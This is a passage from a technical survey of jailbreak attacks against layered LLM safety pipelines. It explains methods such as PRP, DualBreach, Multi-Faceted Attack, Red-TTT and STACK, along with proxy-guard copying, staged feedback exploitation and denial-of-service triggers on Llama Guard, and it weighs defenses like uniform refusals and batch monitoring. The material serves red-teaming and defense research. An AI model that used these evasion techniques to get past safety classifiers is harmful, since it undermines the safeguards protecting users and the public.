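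PISanitizer's dilemma may be more fundamental, since an injection has to influence the target model somehow. But it assumes that text that works as an instruction to the target model will also work on the small model. The main GCG tests used the same model for both roles, so the assumption was safe there. An attacker might instead write an instruction that applies only when the user makes a specific request. The small model isn't given the user's request, so it might give such an instruction little attention. MELON failed in a similar way when attackers found instructions that took effect only in the agent's real run.

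The method also depends on documents not containing legitimate instructions. An email that asks the reader to do something, or a manual full of steps, could look like an attack. The method cannot screen the user's own prompt for jailbreaks, because the target model is supposed to follow the instructions in that prompt.

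## How can one prompt fool the guard and the language model together?

Getting past a guard conflicts with getting an answer from the target model. Stating the request clearly helps get an answer but also makes the request easier for the guard to detect. A disguised request is more likely to pass the guard, but the target model may still refuse it or answer a different question.

Most jailbreaks are designed to fool only the target model. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested existing attacks against six filters, most of which checked both the prompt and the answer. Without a filter, an attack called Adaptive drew harmful answers from Mistral-7B for 99% of requests, but on average only 4% of its attempts got past a filter. CodeChameleon, which hides the request inside a coding task, got past the filters 31% of the time but worked on only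 42% of requests even without a filter.

Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one of the six filters. But a company is unlikely to run all six, and they disagreed widely. CodeChameleon always got past one filter and essentially never got past three others. The attacks were static, so the results show how prompts perform when nobody designed them to evade a guard.

### Two aims in one formula

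Let $q_0$ be the harmful request, $q$ the prompt the attacker sends, $f_q(q)$ the input guard's score and $m(q)$ the target model's answer. A judge $J$ rates how fully the answer fulfills the original request, and $\tau$ is the lowest rating that counts as success. The attacker's problem is then

$$
\min_{q}\; f_q(q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(q_0, m(q)) \ge \tau .
$$

If the pipeline also has an output guard, the answer must satisfy $f_r(m(q)) < t_r$. The attacker only needs to get $f_q(q)$ below the input guard's threshold, but a lower score leaves a margin for error, which helps when the attacker can only estimate the score.

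Gradient searches cannot easily enforce a strict condition on the answer, so attackers can replace it with a weighted sum of two losses:

$$
L(q) = \lambda_g L_{\text{guard}}(q) + \lambda_m L_{\text{model}}(q) .
$$

$L_{\text{guard}}$ is small when the guard rates the prompt as safe, and $L_{\text{model}}$ is small when the target model is likely to comply. Three invented prompts show why the weights matter. In these examples, each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the attacker wants to raise, and the guard blocks any prompt it rates as at least 50% likely to be harmful.

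| Prompt | Guard's probability of harm | Probability that the model complies | Sum with equal weights | Sum with the guard's weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 1.02 | 1.94 |
| C | 40% | 50% | 1.20 | 1.71 |

With equal weights, the search selects prompt B, which the guard blocks. Doubling the guard's weight makes the search select C, which passes and works half the time. If the guard's weight is more than about 3.5 times the model's, the search selects A, which passes easily but gets an answer only one time in ten.

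*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found this kind of conflict in a real search. JBShield is a detector that checks the target model's internal representations for two signals, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaks. When the search lowered the toxic signal, the jailbreak signal rose sharply. Lowering only the jailbreak signal took a few steps, but the resulting prompts drew no harmful answers. In the best of these settings, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, and nearly half of the strings that evaded the detector produced nothing harmful.

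In tests on three Claude models, however, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found one attack that evaded Anthropic's classifier at least 92% of the time while degrading the models' capabilities by less than 5%.

### PRP: a string that the target model repeats

An output guard reads only what the target model writes, so the attacker cannot put text in front of it directly. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *PRP*, got the target model to do this for them. Their attack uses a universal string $\Delta$, which makes the guard pass any response that begins with it, and some carrier text $c$, which makes the target model begin any answer with $\Delta$. In the ideal case,

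$$
f_r(\Delta \cdot r) < t_r \;\text{ for every response } r, \qquad m(c \cdot q) = \Delta \cdot m(q) \;\text{ for every prompt } q,
$$

where the dot means joining two pieces of text. Suppose the attacker already has a jailbreak $q$ that works on the target model without a guard. Adding $c$ in front of it gives

$$
f_r(m(c \cdot q)) = f_r(\Delta \cdot m(q)) < t_r ,
$$

so the guard lets the harmful answer through. Real strings and carrier texts meet these definitions only part of the time.

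The search for $\Delta$ started with 20 harmful responses written by an uncensored model. It replaced tokens in a 20-token string and kept the version that did most to make the guard call all 20 responses harmless. With white-box access to the guard, the search used gradients to choose candidate replacements. With black-box access, it tried random replacements but still needed the guard's output probabilities, not just its verdict.

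The carrier text contains up to ten harmless questions with answers, and every answer starts with $\Delta$. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so the target model usually starts its own answer with $\Delta$ too. The attacker can write the carrier text without access to the target model. Zhan and colleagues' attack on paraphrasers also used one string to steer a model and another to get through its defense.

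The attack has two parts because gradients cannot pass from an output guard back to the prompt. The guard reads a finished response, which the target model writes by repeatedly adding the most likely next token. A tiny change to the prompt usually leaves every token the same, so the guard's score doesn't change. A slightly larger change may switch one token and alter everything after it. The gradient is therefore zero or undefined, so it can't guide the search.

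An attacker could instead test each candidate prompt on the whole pipeline, but that would take a lot of computation. The white-box version of PRP compares 256 strings per round for up to 500 rounds, and the guard checks each string with all 20 responses, or up to 2.56 million checks. In a search of the same size over prompts, the target model would also have to generate a new response for each check. At 100 tokens per response, finding a single string would require generating up to 256 million tokens.

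A longer $\Delta$ has more influence on the guard, but the target model is less likely to copy it exactly. If the model copied each token correctly 99% of the time, it would reproduce a 20-token string 82% of the time and an 80-token string 45% of the time. Mangaokar and colleagues tested lengths from 5 to 80 tokens and found that 15 to 20 worked best.

### How much the guards still helped

Mangaokar and colleagues added PRP to two existing attacks, GCG and PAP, and tested them on models protected by Llama 2 70B or Vicuna-33B. Both guards were general chat models that the team prompted to judge whether a response was harmful. The ranges below cover both guards and, in the last column, both white-box and black-box access.

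| Target model and attack | No guard | With a guard | With a guard, using PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B, GCG | 90% | 14–16% | 55–73% |
| Vicuna-33B, PAP | 88% | 52–64% | 84–92% |
| Guanaco-13B, GCG | 88% | 14–21% | 73–95% |
| Guanaco-13B, PAP | 84% | 33–50% | 70–88% |
| Llama 2 70B, PAP | 66% | 44–56% | 74–76% |

Random search did about as well as gradients, so hiding a guard's weights would not have helped much. PRP also worked in a test where the attacker had no access to the guard and used strings developed on four small open models. PAP's success rate against Vicuna-33B was 88% without a guard, 12% with a GPT-3.5 guard, and 88% again when PRP was added. Against Llama 2 70B, the rates were 66%, 0% and 80%.

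The team also tried plain harmful requests on models with little or no safety training, which left the guard as the only real barrier. Mistral-7B answered 99% of these requests without a guard and 8% with Llama 2 70B as the guard. PRP raised the rate to 89% with black-box access and 98% with white-box access. The guard had ten times as many parameters as the target, so a lack of capacity was probably not the main problem.

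In Mangaokar and colleagues' main test, PRP had a lower success rate than the original attack had without a guard in 11 of the 24 combinations of target, attack, guard and access. They nonetheless write that PRP always matches or exceeds that rate, and conclude from this that the guards add little safety. Many of the gaps are small, but GCG's success rate on Vicuna-33B fell from 90% without a guard to 55–73% when PRP was used against one. The carrier text may have interfered with GCG's fragile strings, although GCG did much better on Guanaco.

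The comparison also mixes the guard's effect with that of the examples in the carrier text. Those examples can make the target model more likely to answer, which probably explains why PAP did better against the guarded Llama 2 than against the unguarded one. To measure the guard's effect alone, a tester would have to send the same PRP prompts to the target model with and without the guard.

Some of the successes may not be harmful answers. The test counted any response that got past the guard and contained no refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". A target model that has just read ten harmless questions and answers might produce another harmless answer, which would count as a successful attack. PRP clearly gets responses past output guards, but these figures don't reliably show how many of those responses were harmful.

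An input guard stops PRP fairly easily. In later tests with Llama Guard 3 in that role, Huang, Xiu and colleagues (2025), in *DUALBREACH*, found that PRP never succeeded on two of three sets of requests. PRP's universal string was meant for a guard that reads the response. The input guard instead read the attacker's whole prompt, which Huang and colleagues say has an easily recognized pattern.

### DualBreach: aiming at both models from the start

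DualBreach, the attack that Huang and colleagues developed, is meant for input guards and has three stages.

1. It writes a benign-looking prompt. The attacker begins with the opening of the desired harmful answer and has a language model work backward to an innocent-sounding prompt that might lead to it.
2. If the guard is hidden, the attacker trains a proxy for it. The attacker sends the real guard a varied set of texts, records its labels and trains a small classifier to reproduce them.
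3. The attacker adjusts the prompt using gradients from the guard or its proxy and from a local language model that stands in for the target.

The third stage has three aims: to lower the guard's probability of harm, to make an agreeable opening such as "Sure" more likely, and to make a refusal less likely. The part of the loss that concerns the language model is

$$
L_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{comply}} - L_{\text{refuse}} ,
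$$

where each term is small when the corresponding opening is likely. Gradients work here, unlike in PRP, because an input guard reads the prompt directly and the search needs only the probabilities of the first words of the answer, not a finished response. Huang and colleagues write the full objective as a weighted sum, but their procedure alternates, taking a step to satisfy the guard and then one to satisfy the language model. It queries the real system only after the prompt works on the local model.

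Huang and colleagues trained a proxy for OpenAI's moderation service with only 1,100 queries and one for Google's with 1,600, or 100 for each category of harm. Choosing texts that were either as different from each other as possible or typical of each category reduced the number of queries by up to 96%.

The proxies' accuracy is harder to judge. The OpenAI proxies' pass rates were usually within a few percentage points of the real service's. But the real service passed 86% to 99% of plain harmful requests in these tests, and a proxy can match that rate by passing almost everything. Google's service was stricter, and the proxies for it were often too lenient, with pass rates up to 31 percentage points higher than the service's. An attacker relying on them would wrongly expect many prompts to get past Google's service.

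*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes a more elaborate way to copy a hidden guard. The attack trains the copy by reinforcement learning and keeps generating queries on which the copy and the original disagree, because those reveal the most about the boundary between what the original allows and what it blocks.

### What DualBreach reveals about Llama Guard 3

In its best-known result, DualBreach had an average success rate of 93.67% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 behind Llama Guard 3. The test used 100 requests from each of three collections and allowed up to 40 queries per request. Successful attacks took 1.77 queries on average. Llama Guard 3's weights are public, so this result did not depend on a proxy for the guard.

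PAP, which only rewrites requests persuasively, without targeting the guard, already reached an 88.33% success rate with 3.43 queries per success. DualBreach raised that rate by about five percentage points and roughly halved the number of queries. More importantly, Llama Guard 3 did little to stop either attack.

Tests with only one attempt per request show which parts of DualBreach mattered. These are averages over the three collections.

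| Prompt | Passes Llama Guard 3 | Passes Google's moderation service | Succeeds against GPT-4 behind Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 20% | 41% | 6% |
| PAP | 77% | 32% | 50% |
| DualBreach's starting prompt alone | 95% | 35% | 56% |
| Full DualBreach | 95% | 43% | 61% |

The starting prompt accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The joint optimization didn't get any more prompts past Llama Guard 3, and it added only 13 successes against GPT-4 out of 300 requests, a gain that could be due to chance. Llama Guard 3 seems to rely heavily on how openly a prompt states its purpose. Young's tests were consistent with this, as guards missed most harmful requests that sounded like ordinary business.

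Google's service let the rewritten prompts through about as often as the plain requests, or less often. Huang and colleagues had prepared these prompts using Llama Guard 3, and the prompts might have got through more often if prepared with a good proxy for Google's service instead. The service may also block many prompts whether or not they are harmful, and without its false positive rate on similar harmless prompts, it is unclear whether it recognized the attacks.

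Llama Guard 3 may also have let some of the rewritten prompts through because they were no longer harmful. In the paper's example, a request to design an assassination weapon becomes a question about preventing assassinations. A guard should let that question through, and a good answer would be of little use to an assassin.

The judge could have counted such answers as successes. Its score was

$$
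J = \tfrac{1}{2} K + \tfrac{1}{2} H ,
$$

where $K$ is 1 if the answer contains no refusal keywords and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the answer matches the harmful intent. An attack succeeded if $J$ was at least 0.7. An answer without refusal keywords therefore needed an $H$ of only 0.4.

For one of the three collections, Huang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to check GPT-4's answers as well as the prompts. DualBreach's success rate fell only from 91% to 90%, while PAP's fell from 80% to 67%. These results are consistent with Llama Guard 3 missing harmful answers, but also with the answers containing little harm. A stricter judge that compared each answer with the original request could distinguish between these explanations. In response to the attack, Huang and colleagues built EGuard, which combines five guards.

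### Adding an image

Models that accept images give the attacker another way in. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Attack*, combined three attacks, each aimed at a different defense:

- To get around the target model's safety training, the prompt asks for two contrasting answers, in the hope that one will be harmful.
- To fool the guards, the attacker adds a string that makes them label text as safe and tells the target model to repeat it at the end of its answer. This is close to PRP, except that the string is also meant to fool the input guard.
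- To override the operator's safety instructions, the attacker alters an image so that the model's vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, represents it much like a harmful instruction.

Yang and colleagues attribute the first attack's success to how developers train models. During training, a reward model scores answers, often combining helpfulness and safety into one number, so a helpful but partly harmful answer can outscore a refusal. Three public reward models scored the double answer above a refusal in 58% to 98% of cases, depending on the reward model and on which model had written the answers. Commercial developers may use different reward models, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for their products.

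The combined attack succeeded 58.5% of the time on average across 17 models, according to a majority of five human judges. Llama Guard 3, used as an automatic judge, overestimated the success rate on GPT-4.1 (40%, compared with 20% from the human judges) and underestimated it on GPT-4V (22.5%, compared with 47.5%). Using Llama Guard 3 as a judge is a particular problem here because the answers may contain a string designed to fool guards.

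Yang and colleagues report that their combined attack beat the next-best attack on commercial models by 34% in relative terms, or about 13 percentage points. GPTFuzzer, an older attack that uses only text, did better on Gemini 2.0 Pro and Grok 2 Vision. But it failed completely on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where the combined attack succeeded 42.5% and 20% of the time.

Combining the parts of the attack can make it less successful than using one part alone. On six open models without extra guards, the altered image alone succeeded 60% of the time on average, the double-answer prompt alone 63%, and the full combination 73%. But on Qwen-VL-Chat, the combination succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the image alone and 65% for the prompt alone. On two other models, the combination did no better than the best single part. Each test used about 40 requests, but the drop on Qwen-VL-Chat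 is too large to be chance.

The strings were also less universal than they first appeared. Yang and colleagues developed them using two older versions of Llama Guard and then tried them on other guards. The strings got every request in one collection past Llama Guard 3, but only 5% of those in another.

The altered images transferred better. One image made for LLaVA-1.6 succeeded 44.3% of the time across nine other models. Yang and colleagues suspect that many models represent images in similar ways, so an image that fools one is likely to fool others.

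### Attackers that learn during the attack

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines elements of existing attacks on input filters, safety training and output checks into a single prompt. Other recent work trains the attacking model on feedback from the guarded pipeline.

Such training can stall at the guard. The attacking model typically writes a group of prompts, and the training rewards those that do better than the rest of the group. If a blocked prompt and a refused one both earn nothing, the model cannot tell that the refused one at least got past the guard. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, suggest giving partial credit for reaching the target model. In their method, a prompt with reward $r_i$ gets the training signal

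$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1} ,
$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that, of 12 prompts, the guard blocks nine and the target model refuses three. If all 12 earn zero, every signal is zero and the attacker learns nothing. If reaching the target earns 0.2, the three refused prompts get a signal of about +0.8 and the nine blocked ones about −0.3, so the attacker learns to write more prompts like the three.

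Partial credit also creates a shortcut, because an attacker could earn it by writing harmless prompts. Liu, Kemik and their team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia encountered a related problem in earlier tests of the bank's guards. When people checked the attacks that had been rewarded as successful, they found fewer real successes than the rewards indicated. Some responses had broken a different rule from the one the attack targeted.

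Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, train the attacker separately for each harmful request. It writes eight prompts, sees how the target model responds, adjusts its own weights and repeats this for 15 rounds. Because one success is enough, the training signal concentrates on the best prompts instead of trying to raise the average:

$$
A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - \frac{1}{n} ,
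$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts in the update. A larger $\beta$ gives more of the weight to the highest-scoring prompt, and Hu and colleagues raise it from round to round.

They ran the attack on Llama 3 8B with three input guards in place during training, and compared it with an attacker that also had 120 attempts but never learned from them.

| Input guard | Attacker that does not learn | Red-TTT |
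|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 45.5% | 59.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 49.5% | 62.0% |

Learning raised the attack's success rate by about 13 points with or without a guard. Each guard still lowered Red-TTT's success rate by 14 to 19 points, even though the attacker had trained against it. The guards' benefit is modest but real, and the evidence for it is better than PRP's tests provide because the same attack ran with and without the guard.

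The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash reassess Red-TTT's results on unguarded models, using the same instructions as the original judge. The success rate fell from 66% to 45.5% on Llama 3 8B, and from 47.5% to 7.5% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Under a stricter standard that also required useful answers, the rates were 31% and 6%. Red-TTT stayed ahead of the attacker that did not learn under every judge, but its lead on gpt-oss-20b shrank from 20 percentage points to 3.5.

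## What happens when a pipeline is attacked one stage at a time?

An attacker who learns that a prompt got past the guard, even if the target model then refused it, can keep the part that worked and change the rest. Suppose a pipeline has an input guard, a target model and an output guard, and each of these three stages yields to one candidate in 1,000. An attacker who can see which stage blocked each request solves them in order and expects to need about 3,000 trials. If the pipeline reveals only that a request failed, the attacker has to get all three right at once and expects to need about a billion. For stages that yield with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the expected numbers of trials are

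$$
N_{\text{seen}} = \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \frac{1}{p_3} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3} .
$$

A fourth stage of the same strength would add 1,000 trials to the first number and multiply the second by 1,000.

The figure of a billion trials assumes that the stages are independent, so passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another. If the same rewording tends to get past two stages, the blind search takes far fewer trials. The figure of 3,000 assumes that a solved stage stays solved. If each candidate for a later stage instead has a 50% chance of spoiling each earlier solution, the second stage takes 2,000 trials and the third takes 4,000. With 1,000 for the first stage, the total is 7,000, which is still far less than a billion, so an attacker who gets feedback can tolerate a lot of interference between stages.

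### The pipeline that STACK attacked

McKenzie and colleagues, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this idea on a pipeline they built. They called the attack STACK, short for "staged attack", and published the work in March 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference.

McKenzie and colleagues targeted Qwen3-14B, an open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. They placed the same guard before and after it, and tried six guards in turn. Four were purpose-built, and two were ordinary chat models prompted to judge whether a text was harmful. For each guard, they set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of 4,000 harmless queries. Some of these queries came from a collection of questions that models often refuse by mistake, so the same thresholds would probably block less than 15% of ordinary traffic.

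The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT and ClearHarm. StrongREJECT's 313 requests range from disinformation to illegal goods, and many could also have a legitimate purpose. ClearHarm covers weapons that could cause mass casualties, and none of its requests has an innocent interpretation. The team first ran PAP, Best-of-N and ReNeLLM, three existing attacks that do not account for the guards. ReNeLLM rewords a request and hides it inside a task such as completing code. The table gives attack success rates (ASR).

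| Guard | PAP, StrongREJECT | PAP, ClearHarm | ReNeLLM, ClearHarm | Best-of-N, ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B with a prompt | 33% | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B with a prompt | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

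A guard's value can depend greatly on the requests. WildGuard held ReNeLLM to a 4% success rate on StrongREJECT but stopped none of ReNeLLM's attacks on ClearHarm.

The best guard was Gemma 2 with a page-long prompt. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google made by training the same base model further as a guard. A stricter threshold can't explain the difference, because both pipelines refused the same share of harmless queries. But the prompt may have suited this test unusually well. It instructed Gemma to ignore any purpose the user claimed. Of its two worked examples, the harmful one was a question about poisons presented as an academic exercise, which is the kind of disguise that PAP produces.

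Gemma still let through 12% of the PAP attacks on StrongREJECT. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that PAP can make requests with a possible legitimate use look benign, and that the answers then take on a responsible tone. The pipeline seemed to stop these attacks on ClearHarm, where requests are harder to make look benign.

### Breaking it in stages

STACK uses PAP to persuade the target model and adds a universal string for each guard. As in PRP, the target model repeats the string meant for the output guard in its answer, so that it reaches the output guard. The attacker works through the stages in order, because a request blocked by the input guard gives no information about the later stages. In the search for the output guard's string, a candidate counts as a failure if it sets off the input guard, which helps the full attack keep getting past the first stage.

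The team could see only whether each guard had blocked a request. According to the paper's settings, one search against the input guard ran for 1,024 rounds, with 16 candidates per round and 16 requests per candidate, or roughly 262,000 checks. The team ran 20 such searches. Each used far more checks than the 1,000 trials in the simple calculation, partly because one string has to work on many requests.

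The searches took a total of 507 hours of computing on H100s, which are high-end Nvidia chips, and cost about $1,000. Searches against the output guard took 436 of those hours because the target model had to write an answer every time the team tested a string. The total leaves out the cost of finding good settings for the search, which McKenzie and colleagues call considerable.

The finished attack succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests, where PAP alone had never succeeded. The input guard blocked anything scoring above 0.047. The PAP version of one request about chemical weapons scored 0.9998, and adding the strings lowered that to 0.014. The answer's score fell from 0.996 to 0.002, below a threshold of 0.011, and both final scores were typical of harmless text.

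The 71% comes from the best of four pairs of strings. This is a fair measure of risk because a real attacker could also try several pairs and keep the best. The team repeated the test with three other target models and with StrongREJECT, and the success rate stayed above 30% in every case.

A success here means that the pipeline released an answer it should have blocked, though the answer wouldn't necessarily help anyone build a weapon. The judge was strict, and the team removed the guard-fooling string from each answer first so that it couldn't fool the judge too. But the sample answer in the paper lists chemicals used in past attacks and describes their effects, and much of that information is in encyclopedias. A stronger target model could give more dangerous answers to the same prompts.

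### What the layers still achieved

PAP succeeded on 99% of ClearHarm requests when the target model had no guards and 71% when the pipeline protected it, so the pipeline still stopped more than a quarter of the attacks. Both figures count a request as broken if any of 40 rewordings works. If every request were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would be about 11% without guards and 3% with the pipeline, which is a larger proportional difference.

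Most of this loss occurred because the parts of the attack interfered with each other. The best strings got past the guards almost every time, but they also distracted the target model, whose answers became less helpful or went off topic. STACK did worse than PAP even when the target model had no guards. The guards therefore protected the system indirectly, by forcing the attacker to add distracting text to the prompt.

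Attackers may be able to avoid much of that loss. STACK optimized each part separately, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that future versions could penalize strings that spoil an earlier stage. The attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) already combines its parts with little interference. It uses an automated search to get past the classifiers and a simple human-written jailbreak to get past the target model. It barely degraded the three Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, though those models are much more capable than Qwen3-14B and may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

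### An attacker who cannot see the stages

The team also tried to attack the Gemma pipeline without learning which stage had blocked a request. They built a proxy pipeline whose guards were Qwen3 models with a much simpler prompt, searched for attack strings on it, and used them against the Gemma pipeline. This attack succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests. The searches took only 15 hours on an H100 and cost about $30, because the team could read the proxy guards' exact scores and test the output guard without generating answers.

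To save time in this test, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best strings by trying them on Gemma's input and output guards separately, which a real attacker could not do. A real attacker would have to try pairs of strings on the whole pipeline. Ten searches per guard give at most 100 pairs, so this would take longer but looks feasible.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop from 71% to 33% came from hiding the stages. The two attacks also differed in the length of the strings, the requests used in the search and the number of searches, and nobody reran the first attack without the stage feedback. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a summary for general readers, does call that feedback critical to the attack's effectiveness.

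### Streamed answers

Both guards in the STACK pipeline read complete texts, whereas many commercial services stream the answer to the user as the model writes it. Streaming would have stopped the transferred attack, because its string for the output guard worked only at the end of an answer, and a streaming guard would have read the harmful part first. The team tried and failed to transfer a string that worked at the beginning. The 71% attack would not face the same obstacle, because its string came first.

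Streaming may also show an attacker the opening of a harmful answer before the guard cuts it off. McKenzie and colleagues warn that an attacker could collect such openings over many requests and piece together much of the full answer. How much text the user sees depends partly on the guard's speed. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) found that guards running alongside the target model took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so even the slowest could keep up with a model that writes 100 tokens a second. A service can also briefly hold back the latest tokens until the guard has checked them, but this doesn't help if the guard needs several more sentences to recognize the harm.

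### Two commercial pipelines

McKenzie and colleagues used the same approach in 2025 to find weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Both services revealed which stage had blocked a request. The output check, for example, stopped an answer partway through or blocked the next message.

The team attacked each component of Opus 4 separately and combined the results into one reusable prompt. This prompt drew harmful answers to 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all of them when a language model could also reword the questions. The details of the attack differed from those of STACK; for example, PAP did not work on Opus 4.

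The arithmetic also assumes that some candidates succeed, which was not true at first in the attack on Opus 4. The input classifier blocked every candidate and none looked better than another, so the automated search made no progress until the team found, by hand, a trick that worked some of the time. Knowing which stage blocked a candidate is of little use to an attacker if the first stage blocks them all. Davies and colleagues later developed a search that needs no such starting point, although this took months.

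With GPT-5, the team again got past both the input classifier and the target model. A slower check flagged the conversation after the answer was complete, and GPT-5 then blocked later harmful answers more readily. The attacker therefore needed a new, unlinked conversation for each harmful answer. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

### Hiding which stage blocked a request

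McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. For instance, when a guard blocks a request, the target model could write the refusal, so that the user can't tell a block from an ordinary refusal. To make response times equal, they also recommend running every stage even after an early one has blocked the request, and replying only when all of them have finished.

Equal timing adds little computation if the guard rarely blocks requests. When an input guard blocks a share $b$ of requests, running the target model on those too increases the model's workload by $b/(1-b)$. The increase is about 0.1% if the guard blocks 0.1% of requests, and 18% if it blocks 15%.

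Streaming is a bigger obstacle, because stopping an answer partway reveals that the prompt passed the input guard and that the target model complied. To hide this, the service would have to hold back every answer until the output guard had read all of it. Even with identical refusals, an attacker could learn about one stage by sending prompts that only that stage is likely to block. Hiding which stage refused would therefore raise the number of trials an attacker needs, but probably not close to the product in the formula.

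Anthropic had not adopted this advice by November 2026. According to its developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's API reports refusals in three ways. A classifier block comes with a special label, a failed input check produces an error code, and a refusal by the target model arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that a classifier block usually names the policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity. The response also shows whether the block came before the answer began or partway through.

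This is close to the opposite of what McKenzie and colleagues recommended, but it helps developers whose harmless work in biology or security sometimes sets off the classifiers. A developer who knows that a classifier blocked a request can send it to another Claude model, and the API can do so automatically. If every block looked like an ordinary refusal, the developer would not know whether to rephrase, switch models or give up. A compromise might be to hide the stage only where false alarms are rare and the possible harm is severe.

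Anthropic normally doesn't charge for requests blocked before any output, but it does in three categories, including biology, where it measures few false positives. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge may deter casual attackers more than serious ones. The search by Davies and colleagues against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330. Even at one cent per query, it would have cost $6,600, which a well-funded group could easily afford.

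### Guards that attackers cannot copy

Hiding the stages does nothing against strings developed on a proxy. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using guards unlike any model the attacker can obtain to counter such strings. A company could train its guard on private data or start from a model it has never released. It should also avoid publishing close relatives of the guard or selling access to it as a separate moderation service.

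The transfer test suggests that a guard must be very different from the attacker's proxy to resist transferred attacks. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 come from different companies, and the proxy's prompt was much simpler than the real one, yet a third of the attacks still worked. Choosing a less popular open guard would probably not be enough. A large AI company can build a guard from a private model, but most businesses that run their own pipelines depend on open model families. Keeping the model private may not protect the guard for long, since attackers can train a copy from its verdicts, as DualBreach did. McKenzie and colleagues did not test whether a guard built from a private model would resist transfer better.

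*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also recommends making the input and output filters independent of each other. Its tests of commercial models used fixed combinations of known tricks and left out methods that search against a live system, including the one STACK used to find its strings. The results therefore don't show whether current pipelines can withstand a staged attack.

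### Watching for the search itself

A staged search is conspicuous because the guards block a huge number of very similar requests. Davies and colleagues needed 660,000 queries for Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 for GPT-5's input classifier, using accounts that were exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the repeated blocks would probably have ended the search early. McKenzie and colleagues likewise expected that Anthropic would have banned their account if it had not approved the experiments. Davies and colleagues therefore call for batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, and UK AISI gives developers the same advice.

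This kind of monitoring is much less effective against a transferred attack. The attacker searches on the proxy, where the company can't see it, and sends the real pipeline only the 40 rewordings that PAP produces for each request. Trying different pairs of strings would add to that number, but the total could still be thousands of times smaller than in a direct search.

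## What new weaknesses does a guard bring with it?

Attackers can use a guard to harm the people it is meant to protect. They can make it refuse harmless requests, stall it, corrupt its training, or learn from what it refuses. Most attacks on guards instead try to get something harmful past them, and a successful one leaves the system roughly as exposed as it would be without the guard.

### Making a guard block harmless requests

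Many programs insert what a user types into a stored template before sending it to a language model. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attacker who alters that template, either through a software flaw or by offering a doctored template for download. The attacker plants a short text $d$ that the guard then reads with every request $u$. The aim is the reverse of a jailbreak:

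$$
f_q(u + d) \ge t_q \quad \text{for as many harmless requests } u \text{ as possible,}
$$

where $f_q$ is the guard's score and $t_q$ its threshold. This is a denial-of-service attack, meaning one that stops people from using a service.

The search starts with an openly harmful request, which the guard already blocks. It then replaces and deletes tokens, favoring versions that are short and no longer sound harmful but still set off the guard. The result is usually a jumble of word fragments that someone skimming the template could overlook. With white-box access, planted texts averaging 34 to 56 characters blocked these shares of harmless requests:

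| Guard | Text at the end | Text at the beginning | Text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 68% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 94% | 84% |

The newer versions were easier to trigger. Llama Guard 3 also missed most harmful prompts in Young's tests, so a guard can miss disguised harm and still wrongly flag text because of a few alarming words. Retraining it to ignore those words could make it miss more real attacks.

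Without access to the weights, the attack still made Llama Guard 3 block about 85% of requests when the attack text was at the start or end of the prompt. Against GPT-4o's own safety training, it caused refusals only 12% to 16% of the time. Texts developed on Llama Guard 3 worked 66% of the time on Llama Guard 2 but under 1% of the time on GPT-4o.

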